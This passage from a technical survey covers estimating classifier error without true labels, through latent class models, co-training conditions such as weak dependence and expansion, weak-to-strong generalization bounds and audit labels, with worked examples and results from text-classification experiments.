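A third classifier of the same kind doesn't help. Each pair disagrees on 9.5% of emails, so the three-view equations give each classifier an error of exactly 5%. That is how often each one misjudges an email's appearance. The equations assume that the classifiers are independent given a two-valued hidden variable, but that variable need not be the true label.

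Statisticians call this a latent class model. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to show that the model's estimated error rates can't exceed the true ones under two assumptions. The classifier's answer must depend on the truth only through the hidden class, and the classifier must be better than chance at reporting that class. Some truly negative cases belong to the hidden "yes" class, where the classifier says yes more often. Its true false alarm rate is an average of the estimated rate and this higher one, so the estimate can't be above the truth. The same reasoning applies to misses. When error rates vary from case to case, Spencer shows that the estimates can be too high or too low.

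One of his examples, from Pepe and Janes, covers three tests of hearing impairment on 666 people and has a trustworthy standard for comparison.

| Test | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, by the standard | Misses, estimated | Misses, by the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

All six estimates are far too low. The model also ranks test 1 about four points ahead of test 2 when the two kinds of error are averaged, but they are level by the standard. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived the formulas behind such three-test estimates and concluded that they have no basis when conditional independence fails.

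A survey in Spencer's paper comes closer to a shared belief. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, and then checked the university's records. The latent class model estimated that the first and third wordings missed 2.1% and 1.2% of the graduates who had such a grade, but the records showed that they missed 26.2% and 25.0%. Presumably many of the same people had forgotten the grade or preferred not to mention it, however the question was worded. The model counted their answers as accurate because they were consistent.

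Keeping the classifiers separate doesn't prevent correlated errors. The philosophy paper *Independent Opinions?* (2013) points out that people who form opinions in complete isolation can still have dependent opinions, because they perceive the same evidence. A judge and a jury who reach their verdicts separately have still heard the same witnesses. Spencer notes that people can even dispute what counts as a correct verdict when the evidence against a guilty defendant is weak.

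### Whether unlabelled data can reveal the dependence

The labels of two classifiers alone can never show that their errors are dependent, because the supervisor might always be right and so have no errors to share. If we know the supervisor's error rate $e_W$ and trust the symmetry assumption, a disagreement rate $d$ below $e_W$ is a warning sign of dependence, but a subtle dependence won't push $d$ that low.

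Graded answers give a little more information about whether the views are independent given the label. Suppose each classifier gives one of three confidence levels and the label has two values. If the views are independent given the label, the $3 \times 3$ table of joint frequencies is the sum of two tables, one for each class, and each of these is a product of row shares and column shares. The determinant of such a sum is zero. A determinant clearly different from zero therefore rules out independence given the label, but a zero determinant doesn't establish it.

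Three classifiers provide only as many numbers as there are unknowns, so none are left over to check the solution. Dependence shows only if the solution is impossible, for example if it includes a negative error rate. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, propose testing for independence by checking whether the exact solution for independent classifiers is consistent with itself. The test's validity depends on a conjecture in algebraic geometry that they couldn't prove, though their experiments on benchmark tasks support it.

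Four classifiers do leave something over. In the symmetric case $1 - 2d_{ij} = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j)$ for each pair, and $1 - 2d$ is just the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate. If we split the four classifiers into two pairs and multiply the two values, we get the same product for every split:

$$(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{34}) = (1-2d_{13})(1-2d_{24}) = (1-2d_{14})(1-2d_{23}).$$

This is a form of the tetrad constraint. When error rates differ between classes, we can use covariances of the answers in place of $1 - 2d$. The constraint holds because the covariance of two independent classifiers is a product with one factor for each, as *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) shows. It holds exactly for two-valued answers and a two-valued label. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given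 a latent variable* that independent variables can violate the classical constraint in nonlinear models, and provide a generalised test that avoids this.

Suppose four classifiers have error rates of 20%, 10%, 30% and 30%. Each pair of classifiers has a score, which is its agreement rate minus its disagreement rate. The four can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two scores in each split gives three products. If the errors are independent, all three products are 0.077. If the errors of the first two classifiers have a covariance of 0.03 (a correlation of 0.25), the product for the split that pairs them rises to 0.096 and the other two don't change. It takes about 3,700 unlabelled examples for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

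Even then, we don't learn whether the first product is too large because classifiers 1 and 2 share mistakes or because 3 and 4 do. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) found the same confusion in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated four medical tests in 504 settings, 1,000 times each, and always made tests 1 and 2 dependent among the people with the disease. Then they fitted a model that assumes independence and looked for pairs whose observed correlation differed from the model's. This method correctly flagged tests 1 and 2 12.1% of the time and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 64.9% of the time. It detected a problem of some kind in 74.3% of the fitted models. The simulated dependence was strong, with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9 within the diseased group. A correlation of 0.19, which is enough to erase the student's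 lead in the example above, would be harder to detect.

Some dependence satisfies the constraint perfectly. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) shows that all three products are equal when one hidden cause lies behind three of the variables and a different hidden cause lies behind the fourth, however the two causes are related. The misleading emails provide an example. The supervisor is now a person who knows the senders and errs on 15% of emails, for reasons unrelated to how the emails look. The student and two other classifiers report appearances, with 5% slips as before. The supervisor disagrees with each of them on about 28% of emails, and they disagree with one another on 9.5%. All three products are 0.357, so the test finds nothing, and the three-view equations give

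| | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.5% | 15% |
| Student | 5% | 18.5% |

The student appears to have cut the error by four fifths, but its error is higher than the supervisor's. This is a realistic situation. A student trained only on the text, with a well-informed person's labels, may well end up judging emails by their appearance, and if it does, so will any other model trained on the same text. The extra classifiers cause the wrong estimate. The two-classifier formula would get this case right, because the supervisor and student are independent here. With a known supervisor error of 15%, it gives the student's error as $(0.2795 - 0.15)/0.7 = 18.5\%$.

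Better statistics cannremove this kind of failure. If all the classifiers' answers reflect appearances rather than the truth, they would be exactly the same in a world where appearances are the truth, and in that world independence holds. A test that uses only the answers must therefore give the same result in both worlds. Evidence about independence has to come partly from knowing how each classifier gets its information. Okkaoglu and colleagues also say that, ideally, analysts would decide in advance which tests are dependent by considering how the tests work.

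*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* showed in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimates, but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard, which here would mean taking the supervisor's labels as the truth. In the refund example, the two mistakes are the same size. The student's correct error is 20%, but assuming independence puts it at 12.5% and taking the supervisor's labels as the truth puts it at 27.5%. Since a certificate shouldn't understate the error, only the higher figure is safe.

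### Finding shared mistakes with audit labels

With audit labels, which are true labels for randomly chosen examples, we can measure the dependence directly by comparing the rate at which both classifiers are wrong with the product of their error rates. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 this way takes about a hundred labels, whereas detecting it without labels takes 3,700 examples and two more classifiers. Hossain and colleagues recommend the same approach for panels of language-model judges, using a small trusted set to measure each judge's accuracy and identify the mistakes that judges share.

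Which examples to label depends on the claim. Shared mistakes don't affect the difference $e_W - e_S$, so labels on disputed examples are enough to rank the two classifiers. But those labels can't show how often both are wrong, because shared mistakes occur only where the classifiers agree. To certify that the student's error is below some number, we also have to check agreed examples. In the refund example, the two classifiers agree on 5,800 customers and are wrong about 500 of them, so if we check 200 agreed cases, we should find about 17 mistakes. If the student's error really were 12.5%, we should find about seven.

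A few labels also make the unlabelled data useful without assuming independence. The method of Mazzetto and colleagues uses true labels only to estimate each classifier's error rate, then combines these estimates with the observed disagreements to find the worst possible error of a majority vote. For three classifiers with the same error rate $e$ and the same disagreement rate $d$ between every pair, with $d$ at least $e$, the worst case is $3(e - d/2)$. Three classifiers that all behave like those in the refund example have $e = 20\%$ and $d = 27.5\%$, so their majority vote is wrong at most 18.75% of the time. Its actual error is about 14.5%, while assuming independence would give 10.4%. The bound is loose but valid, and it shows that the vote is more accurate than any of the three classifiers alone. The bound can show this only when the disagreement rate is more than four thirds of the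 error rate.

### Li and Cai's two worlds

Li and Cai examine how much of this is unavoidable when a student learns from several supervisors and the goal is a low squared error. Their pair of worlds with identical unlabelled data, from the first section, is simple enough to check by hand. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent coin flips, each worth $+1$ or $-1$. A supervisor labels every example $2u + z + v$. The student can represent $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$.

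| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student leaves out $v$, which hurts in the first world, where the supervisor was right about $v$, and helps in the second, where the supervisor had its sign wrong. A second supervisor, with labels $-2u + z - v$, is wrong about $v$ in the first world and right in the second. The best mixture of the two supervisors gives the first a weight of five eighths in one world and three eighths in the other, and we can't tell which mixture to use without true labels.

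If we add any function to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same. We can therefore learn from disagreements how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what error they share. The independence tests fail for the same reason.

Li and Cai point out that a student inherits only the part of its supervisor's errors that it can represent, which the classification formulas don't show. Two supervisors may therefore share many mistakes that their students will never learn, or share few mistakes and pass on all of them. The useful assumption is that each supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the other supervisors' students learn, not that the supervisors' raw errors are independent. With at least three supervisors, this assumption determines everything needed to choose between students except for one unknown number, but it doesn't determine whether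 any student beats its supervisor.

True labels settle both questions, and the proofs include the cost. To decide whether a student beats its supervisor, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the labels, $\gamma$ is the size of the gap between student and supervisor, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. Halving the gap quadruples the cost. Deciding this for many mixtures of supervisors at once costs more only if they raise different questions. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of any wrong verdict, 100 to 110 labels were enough when all the questions were the same, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. When the questions were unrelated, the cost rose from 175 labels to 749.

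If we use $n$ labels to choose the best mixture of $m$ supervisors, the expected excess error is at most a constant times $(m-1)/n$. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the student, so auditing a very large model needn't take more labels than auditing a small one.

These results cover squared error and students that share one linear learning rule, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model. They apply to fine-tuning a whole network only as far as a linear approximation describes it. All the experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors are accurate but bad for their students, or the reverse.

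## Weaker conditions than independence, and what they still guarantee

Real views are rarely independent given the label, so theorists have looked for weaker conditions under which co-training still works. Most of these conditions guarantee that the student learns, but they don't provide a way to bound its error from unlabelled data.

### Weak dependence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, proposed weak rule dependence, which limits how much one classifier's answer may reveal about the other's once the true label is fixed. Clark, Curran and Osborne say in *Bootstrapping POS taggers using Unlabelled Data* that the results of Dasgupta and colleagues still hold under this condition. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* criticises Abney for defining the condition without explaining what it means in practice.

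With two labels, we can work out how much dependence such a bound tolerates. Within one true class, let $a$ be the share of examples on which the supervisor gives its less common answer, $b$ the same share for the student, and $c$ the covariance between these answers. If both classifiers favour the same answer in that class, they disagree on $a + b - 2(ab + c)$ of it. This is at least $b$ whenever

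$$c \le a\left(\tfrac12 - b\right),$$

which means that the student gives its less common answer on at most half of the examples where the supervisor does. (If the two favour different answers, the result is the same as long as $c$ is no lower than $-a(\tfrac12 - b)$.) Over both classes together, the student then gives its less common answers on at most a share $d$ of examples.

To bound the error, we also need the student to give each of its two answers on more than a share $d$ of examples, which we can check without labels. If "no" were its more common answer in both classes, every "yes" would be the less common answer in its class, so there could be at most a share $d$ of them, which breaks this condition. The same argument rules out "yes" as the more common answer in both classes, so the more common answer must differ between them. The student's error is then at most $d$, unless its labels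 are swapped, and a few true labels are enough to tell which is the case.

The limit on $c$ allows more dependence when the classifiers are more accurate. If both err on 20% of each class, $c$ can reach 0.06, a correlation of 0.375. The refund classifiers in the previous section had a correlation of 0.14. If both err on 40%, the limit falls to a correlation of 0.17. We can't determine $c$ from the two classifiers' answers, so we have to assume that it is below the limit.

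Later papers define weak dependence with a constant, but they differ on what the constant limits. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) allows a group of examples in one view and a group in the other to occur together at most $\tau$ times as often as they would under independence. If two classifiers each err 20% of the time and their mistakes meet this condition, the bound still holds for $\tau$ up to 2.5. In the refund example, shared mistakes are 1.56 times as common as under independence.

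In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, set a lower limit instead. Within the positive class, for any sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ of first and second views,

$$P(S_2 \mid S_1) \ge \alpha\,P(S_2)$$

for some $\alpha > 0$. This is enough for learning, but a small $\alpha$ doesn't protect the certificate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ in both classes, a student and a supervisor could each err on 20% of every class and share 92% of their mistakes. They would disagree on only 3.2% of examples, so the bound would put the student's error at 3.2% or less when it is really 20%.

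Abney also proposed an algorithm, Greedy Agreement, which builds two classifiers step by step so that they disagree on as few unlabelled examples as possible. Clark and colleagues report that it classified names about as well as Collins and Singer's earlier method. Their own experiment shows the risk of training for agreement when the classifiers share their inputs. They trained two programs to label words by part of speech, starting with 50 labelled sentences and adding sentences chosen to maximise agreement. Agreement rose from 73% to 98%, but both programs still mislabelled about 14% of words. If they agreed as often on the test text, they shared at least six in seven of their mistakes.

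### Expansion

Balcan and colleagues wanted a condition weaker than weak dependence. They keep the assumption that each view is sufficient, and they use classifiers that are either confident that an example is positive or have no opinion. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the events that the first and the second classifier are confident. The positive class is $\epsilon$-expanding if, for every pair of confident sets,

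$$P(\text{exactly one is confident}) \ge \epsilon\,\min\left[P(\text{both are}),\ P(\text{neither is})\right].$$

Suppose there are 1,000 positives and both classifiers are confident about the same 100 and no others. Neither can supply a label that the other lacks, so co-training stops. An $\epsilon$ of 0.5 rules this out, because it requires at least 50 positives about which exactly one classifier is confident.

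In each round of their method, both classifiers retrain on all the unlabelled examples about which at least one of them is confident, treating these as positive. If the initial classifiers are confident about a share $\rho$ of the positives, the theorem guarantees an error below $\epsilon_{\text{fin}}$, with high probability, after

$$N = O\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\text{fin}}} + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

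rounds. The proof follows the set of positives about which both classifiers are confident. As long as it is smaller than the set about which neither is, it grows by a factor of at least $1 + \epsilon/2$ per round. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, it takes about 15 rounds at that rate to go from 1% of the positives to 30%. Afterwards, the share not yet covered shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per round. The term $1/\rho$ is cautious, since growth by a fixed factor takes a number of rounds proportional only to $\log(1/\rho)$.

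Under independence, one round is enough, because the positives that the first classifier picks out, however few, have second views that are a random sample of the class. Weak dependence also needs only one round. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a second classifier that misses 0.1% of the positives it trains on misses at most 1% of all positives. Under expansion, the second views may come from a small part of the class, so the labels have to spread over several rounds.

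Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with clusters. Suppose that each view's positives fall into 1,000 equally common clusters, and the learner knows that examples in the same cluster have the same label. Under independence, every positive cluster in one view would occur equally often with every positive cluster in the other. Suppose instead that each cluster occurs with only three clusters in the other view. Weak dependence fails, because most pairs of clusters never occur together. But if the links are well spread, as in a random network, the positives are still expanding. One labelled example identifies its own cluster as positive, then three clusters in the other view, then up to six more in the first view, and so on. At that rate, reaching all 1,000 clusters in the second view takes at least nine steps.

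Expansion can hold even when the two views are nearly identical. In another of their examples, the positives in each view fill a box in $D$ dimensions, and the second view copies the first except for one randomly chosen coordinate, which is drawn afresh. The positives expand with an $\epsilon$ proportional to $1/D$.

The student can therefore learn from views that are far from independent, but we can't tell from unlabelled data whether the positives expand. Suppose each view has 3,000 clusters in three groups of 1,000, with many links within each group and none between them. Co-training starts from a positive example in group A and spreads until it covers A. If only A is positive, the positives expand and the student makes no errors. If A and B are both positive, they don't expand, and the student misses half of them. The unlabelled data and the two classifiers are the same in both cases,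 and the classifiers agree on every example. Distinguishing the cases requires a true label from group B.

### When a confident answer can be wrong

The theorem also assumes that each classifier can learn from positive examples alone and never confidently labels a negative example as positive. This is possible for some simple classes. If the positives fill a box, for example, the smallest box around the positives seen so far contains no negatives. Blum and Mitchell's proof doesn't need this assumption, because it uses learners that tolerate random noise. A student trained by an imperfect supervisor will usually violate the assumption from the start. The assumption also includes much of what a certificate is supposed to show, namely that the student's confident answers are right.

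Balcan and colleagues relax the assumption in a heuristic analysis, not a proof. Let $\eta$ be the share of examples whose two views belong to different classes, $v_i$ the share of positives labelled positive after round $i$, and $w_i$ the share of negatives wrongly labelled positive. They suppose that both shares grow in the same way, with some leakage between the classes:

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + \epsilon v_i(1 - v_i) + \eta\,(w_{i+1} - w_i),$$

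with the same equation for $w$ when we swap the two letters, and neither share allowed to exceed 1. Early on, $v$ grows exponentially, and false positives build up more slowly. For small $\epsilon$, $w$ is roughly $\eta \ln(v/v_0)$ times $v$, where $v_0$ is the starting share. After a thousandfold growth, that is about 0.7% of $v$ at a noise rate of 0.001, 7% at 0.01 and 69% at 0.1.

Subtracting one equation from the other shows when accuracy peaks. If the classes are equally common, overall accuracy is $(1 + v - w)/2$, and

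$$(1 + \eta)\,\Delta(v - w) = \epsilon\,(v - w)(1 - v - w).$$

Accuracy therefore rises until $v + w = 1$ and falls afterwards. With equal classes, the student labels half of all examples positive at that point, so anyone who knows the class balance can tell from unlabelled data when to stop. But they can't tell from the same data how accurate the student is then, because its accuracy equals $v$. If training continued indefinitely, both classifiers would label everything positive, so they would agree on 100% of examples and be right on 50%.

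They compared this analysis with simulations on 10,000 clusters per view, half of them positive. Each cluster in the first view was linked to three in the second, and each link led to the wrong class with probability 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, depending on the run. The results matched the analysis qualitatively. The share of positives found rose exponentially, accuracy on negatives fell exponentially after a delay, and overall accuracy began to drop at roughly the predicted point.

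### A student that corrects its supervisor

Lang and colleagues extend expansion to a student that reads the same input as its supervisor, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Instead of linking two views, they link similar inputs, such as a film review and its paraphrases. If the student usually gives similar inputs the same label, and the supervisor correctly labels many paraphrases of the reviews it mislabels, then copying the supervisor's mistakes would make the student mislabel many of those paraphrases too. That would raise its training error, so the student tends not to learn the mistakes.

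The expansion constant $c$ measures how well two groups of examples are linked. If a sufficiently large set makes up a share $u$ of one group, its neighbours must make up more than a share $cu$ of the other. This condition only needs to hold for sets that the student's possible mistakes can produce.

Lang and colleagues require neither separate views nor adversarial robustness. Earlier proofs of this kind required the student, at nearly every input, to give all of the neighbours the same label. Lang and colleagues require it only to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, but they need a somewhat stronger expansion condition, which discounts neighbours reached through only a small share of the links.

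One of their theorems covers examples that the supervisor declined to label. Take a student that always gives neighbours the same label, and suppose that sets of every size expand at the rate $c$ into both the supervisor's correct and its wrong labels. Within a true class, the student's error on the unlabelled examples is then at most

$$\frac{d - c\,e_W}{c\,(1 - 2e_W)},$$

where $e_W$ and $d$ come from the examples that the supervisor did label. With $c = 1$, this is the two-classifier formula that holds under independence. Lower values of $c$ weaken it quickly. For a supervisor that errs on 20% and a disagreement rate of 26%, it gives:

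| Expansion constant $c$ | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 14.8% |
| 0.8 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 28.6% |

Below $c \approx 0.81$, the theorem no longer guarantees that the student has a lower error than the supervisor's 20%.

For examples that the supervisor did label, the error bound for the same kind of student is $d + e_W(1 - \tfrac32 c)$, as long as $d$ isn't too large. Without expansion, the bound would be $d + e_W$, the top of the range in the first section. The student is therefore certain to beat its supervisor in that class if $d$ is below $\tfrac32 c\,e_W$. Unlike agreement under independence, this inequality can rank the student and supervisor, but using it requires knowing $c$ and $e_W$.

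### Measuring the expansion constant takes true labels

Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from finite data, but the data must be labelled, because measuring $c$ requires knowing which examples the supervisor labelled correctly and each example's true class. They tested this on film reviews, with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the supervisor and a linear classifier on SentenceBERT as the student. A language model paraphrased reviews to produce the neighbours. The table covers reviews that the rule labelled, and its disagreement rates and student errors are the worst of five training runs.

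| True class | Expansion $c$ | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound, computed with a tighter version of the theorem, correctly ranks the student above the rule on negative reviews but not on positive reviews, where the student was slightly worse. On reviews that the rule didn't label, the student's error was 16% on negative reviews, against a bound of 37%, and 29% on positive reviews, against a bound of 33%.

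Every column requires true labels, because even the disagreement rate is measured within a true class. Anyone with those labels could count the student's mistakes directly. Lang and colleagues use the check as evidence that expansion occurs in real data and helps explain why students improve, not as a certificate.

The measured $c$ is also approximate. It should be the value for the worst-linked set, but finding that set is computationally intractable, so the reported value is the lowest one found by training the student on many random samples. This search may miss the worst set, which would make $c$ too high and the bound too optimistic. But the paraphrases reach only some of each review's neighbours, an error that lowers the measured $c$.

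Later papers apply the theory without removing the need for labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) computes the bound for a program that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The calculation uses the supervisor's error rate against ground truth and gives a bound of 0.32, while the student's measured error was 0.17. The paper calls the two figures reasonably close, but a bound nearly twice the measured error might lead to rejecting a good student. *COSMOS* (2026), which covers training models across many devices that share only their predicted labels, assumes expansion in its proof.

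People often train a student only on the supervisor's most confident labels. This lowers $e_W$ on the training examples, which improves the bound if nothing else changes. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that a stricter threshold also makes the labelled examples fewer and less like the rest, so they may no longer be well enough linked to the unlabelled ones.

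Another approach uses the disagreement rate without any neighbours. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) relates the student's gain over its supervisor to how much the two disagree. It builds on work that treats training as a projection, in which the student is the closest model to the supervisor among those it can represent. For squared error, if the set of representable models is convex and contains the truth, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the mean squared disagreement between the two.

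This would certify the student from unlabelled data if we knew that the student could represent the truth. Li and Cai's two worlds show why we need to know that. The student and supervisor have a mean squared disagreement of 1 in both worlds, but the truth contains a part that the student can't represent, and the student beats its supervisor in only one world.

### Worst-case bounds from a few true labels

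The bound on a majority vote in the previous section, from Mazzetto and colleagues, makes no assumption about how errors depend on each other.

If we know only how often each classifier errs, then in the worst case no way of combining their answers beats the most accurate one, so we also need to know how often they disagree. Wrongly assuming independence can make the combination worse than any one of them alone. For an odd number $n$ of classifiers with the same error rate $e$, the combination that would be best under independence can have an error as high as $2e - 2e/(n+1)$. With nine classifiers that each err 20% of the time, that is 36%.

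Solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably, gives the vote's worst possible error. Its unknowns are the shares of examples on which each combination of classifiers is wrong. The program finds the shares that make the vote's error as large as possible, given that they can't be negative, must add up to 1 and must match the measured error rates and disagreements.

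With three classifiers, we can solve it by hand. Take a supervisor, a student and a third classifier that err on 20%, 10% and 30% of examples, and let the pairs disagree on 26%, 38% and 34%, as they did in the example with three independent views. For two classifiers with two labels, the share that both get wrong is half of the sum of their error rates minus their disagreement rate. This gives 2% for the supervisor and the student, 6% for the supervisor and the third classifier, and 3% for the student and the third classifier. The vote is wrong when at least two of them are. If $t$ is the share that all three get wrong, the vote's error is

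$$2\% + 6\% + 3\% - 2t = 11\% - 2t.$$

Since $t$ is between 0 and 2%, the error is between 7% and 11%. Under independence, it would be 9.8%. Whatever the dependence, the vote is better than the supervisor, but it may not be better than the student alone.

The unlabelled data contribute to the claim about the vote, but the 10% for the student comes entirely from true labels. In this example, scoring the vote directly on the 400 audit labels is also more precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With the same labels, the 11% has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the classifiers' errors are unrelated, because it contains the sampling errors of all three error rates.

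The method is more useful when we already have the error rates or have many votes to choose from. Twenty classifiers can form more than half a million votes with an odd number of members, and we only need labels to estimate twenty error rates. Mazzetto and colleagues select among such votes with search heuristics, because solving a linear program for each one could take too long. They tested their methods on 45 image classification tasks, using classifiers trained for related tasks. Where these classifiers were inaccurate, the methods were on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a version of Dawid and Skene's model that used the same kind of labelled data but assumed independence.

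## What happened when co-training was tried on text

Nobody can check these weaker conditions without true labels, so what we know about real text comes from experimenters who had the labels and hid most of them from the learner. From 1998 onwards they tried co-training on tasks such as classifying web pages and names, tagging parts of speech and parsing sentences, and it usually raised accuracy. They seldom checked whether the agreement between the two classifiers matched their true error rates, although a few published enough figures for us to make the comparison.

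### Views that come with the text

The web pages of Blum and Mitchell came from the computer science departments of four universities, 1,051 pages in all. Each run began with 3 course home pages and 9 other pages as the labelled set. These are the error rates, averaged over five random divisions into training and test pages:

| | Words on the page | Words in links | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
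| Trained on the 12 labelled pages | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The classifier that used the page halved its error. The link classifier stayed wrong about 12% of the time, perhaps because links contain so few words, as Blum and Mitchell suggest, but its labels were still good enough to train the page classifier. That fits the theory, in which independent mistakes reach the student as random noise. It doesn't prove independence, though, because a learner with only 12 labelled pages can gain from almost any extra labels that are mostly right.

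Nigam and Ghani (2000), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, tested how much it matters that the views are separate. Methods that used a natural, independent split of the features did better than methods that ignored it. Even without a natural split, co-training on a made-up one could still do better than methods that used no split. Du, Ling and Zhou (2010), in *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, point out that the made-up splits were random, and that random splits suit text because it is so redundant. A page that contains "homework" probably also contains "lecture" and "syllabus", so either half of the vocabulary is likely to include some words that indicate the class. But a course page with an unusual vocabulary will be unusual in both halves. A random split can therefore help the learner while violating the independence assumption behind the agreement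 bound.

Collins and Singer sorted names from the New York Times into people, organisations and locations in *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification* (1999). One view was the name's spelling and the other was its context, such as the word "president" in "Maury Cooper, a vice president at S.&P." Instead of labelling examples, they wrote seven spelling rules, such as that any name containing "Mr." is a person and that Microsoft is an organisation. The program used these rules to label some of the names, learned context rules from those labels, and then used the context rules to label names from which it learned more spelling rules. It accepted at most five new rules per category in the first round and raised the limit by five each round.

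Collins and Singer's co-training method classified 91.3% of 877 hand-labelled names correctly. They also ran a control that limited new rules in the same way but kept spelling and context in a single list. It scored 91.2%, one name fewer. An older method by Yarowsky, with neither the limit nor the separate views, scored 81.3%. Nearly all of the ten-point gain therefore came from limiting new rules rather than from separating the views.

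Their second algorithm, CoBoost, explicitly trained two classifiers to agree, an approach that Dasgupta and colleagues later justified in theory. At first, the classifiers ended up agreeing by giving almost every name the same label. This happened because CoBoost selected an unhelpful feature early in training. The feature recorded which of two grammatical constructions a name appeared in, so it applied to every example but was little help in predicting the category. Collins and Singer removed it and made the algorithm add rules for each of the three categories in turn, after which CoBoost scored 91.1%. Without such precautions, classifiers trained to agree can do so by giving every example the same label, like the two spam filters that let everything through.

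### Two programs that read the same words

Clark and colleagues co-trained two part-of-speech taggers that did not have separate views. TnT uses the word itself and the two preceding tags, and C&C uses all of that plus the neighbouring words, so the taggers differ mainly in their statistical models. Starting from 50 labelled sentences, co-training raised C&C's accuracy from 73.2% to 84.3% and TnT's from 81.4% to 84.9%. When each tagger trained on its own output instead (self-training), C&C's accuracy did not change and TnT's rose by less than a percentage point.

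Co-training helped less when more labeled data was available. Starting from 500 sentences, the C&C tagger's accuracy rose from 88.3% to about 92%, and TnT's rose from 91% to about 92%. With the standard training set of roughly 40,000 sentences, co-training produced no significant improvement. The best taggers that started from 50 sentences reached only 86%, compared with nearly 97% for taggers trained on the full set.

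Clark and colleagues sampled many subsets of the new sentences and kept the one that raised agreement most for training, which meant retraining each tagger 2,500 times in their first experiments. Adding every new sentence gave about the same accuracy when each batch was large. They interpret their results as support for the theory that maximising agreement reduces error, but this comparison suggests that most of the benefit came from the extra labels.

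Also in 2003, Steedman, Osborne and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Statistical Parsers from Small Datasets*, co-trained two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In each round, each parser analysed 30 new sentences and passed the 20 it scored highest to the other. With 500 labelled sentences to start from, one parser's score rose from 74.4 to 76.9 out of 100. With 1,000, it rose only from 78.6 to 79.0. The method also helped when the labelled sentences came from a different kind of writing than the newspaper text used for testing, raising the score from 73.6 to 76.8.

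Self-training slightly improved one parser in development tests and harmed the other. Steedman and colleagues took this as evidence that the two are largely independent, but the evidence is weak because it shows only that the parsers respond differently to their own output. Independent parsers would fail on unrelated sentences, and long or ambiguous sentences are hard for any parser. Steedman and colleagues didn't try to maximise agreement between the parsers because that would have taken too much computation.

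Their scores levelled off after about 80 rounds and then began to fall, probably because of mistakes in the analyses that the parsers passed to each other. Pierce and Cardie had described the same problem in 2001, in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*. On the task of marking simple noun phrases, co-training closed 36% of the gap to full supervision before the declining quality of the self-made labels stopped further progress. Such a decline is hard to reconcile with independent views, because random mistakes average out as the training data grow, while mistakes that follow a pattern accumulate.

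### Views invented for the purpose

Some tasks have no natural division into views. In *Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views*, Ng and Cardie worked on one such task, coreference, or deciding which noun phrases in a text refer to the same thing. Their program used 25 features of each pair of phrases, such as whether the two agree in number and how many sentences lie between them. They tried three ways of dividing these features into two views: with a search heuristic, at random, and by type of feature. They trained on one annotated text and 29 unannotated ones.

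Co-training beat the baseline, but self-training did better still. In this version of self-training, seven classifiers trained on different random samples of the labelled data, and an example joined the training set only if all seven gave it the same label. Ng and Cardie conclude that neither co-training view was sufficient, because splitting the features kept a classifier from using features from both views together. They also chose each method's settings by its score on the test texts. The best co-training run peaked at round 220 and fell below the baseline after round 570, so someone without true labels could easily have let it run until it did worse than the baseline.

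The next table compares the four studies that included a competing method that did not use a second view. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last two give F-scores, which account for both missed and false answers.

| Task | How the two classifiers differ | Baseline | Co-training | Rival without a second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Spelling and context | 45.8 | 91.3 | 91.2 |
| Parts of speech, C&C tagger | Statistical model | 73.2 | 84.3 | No change from baseline |
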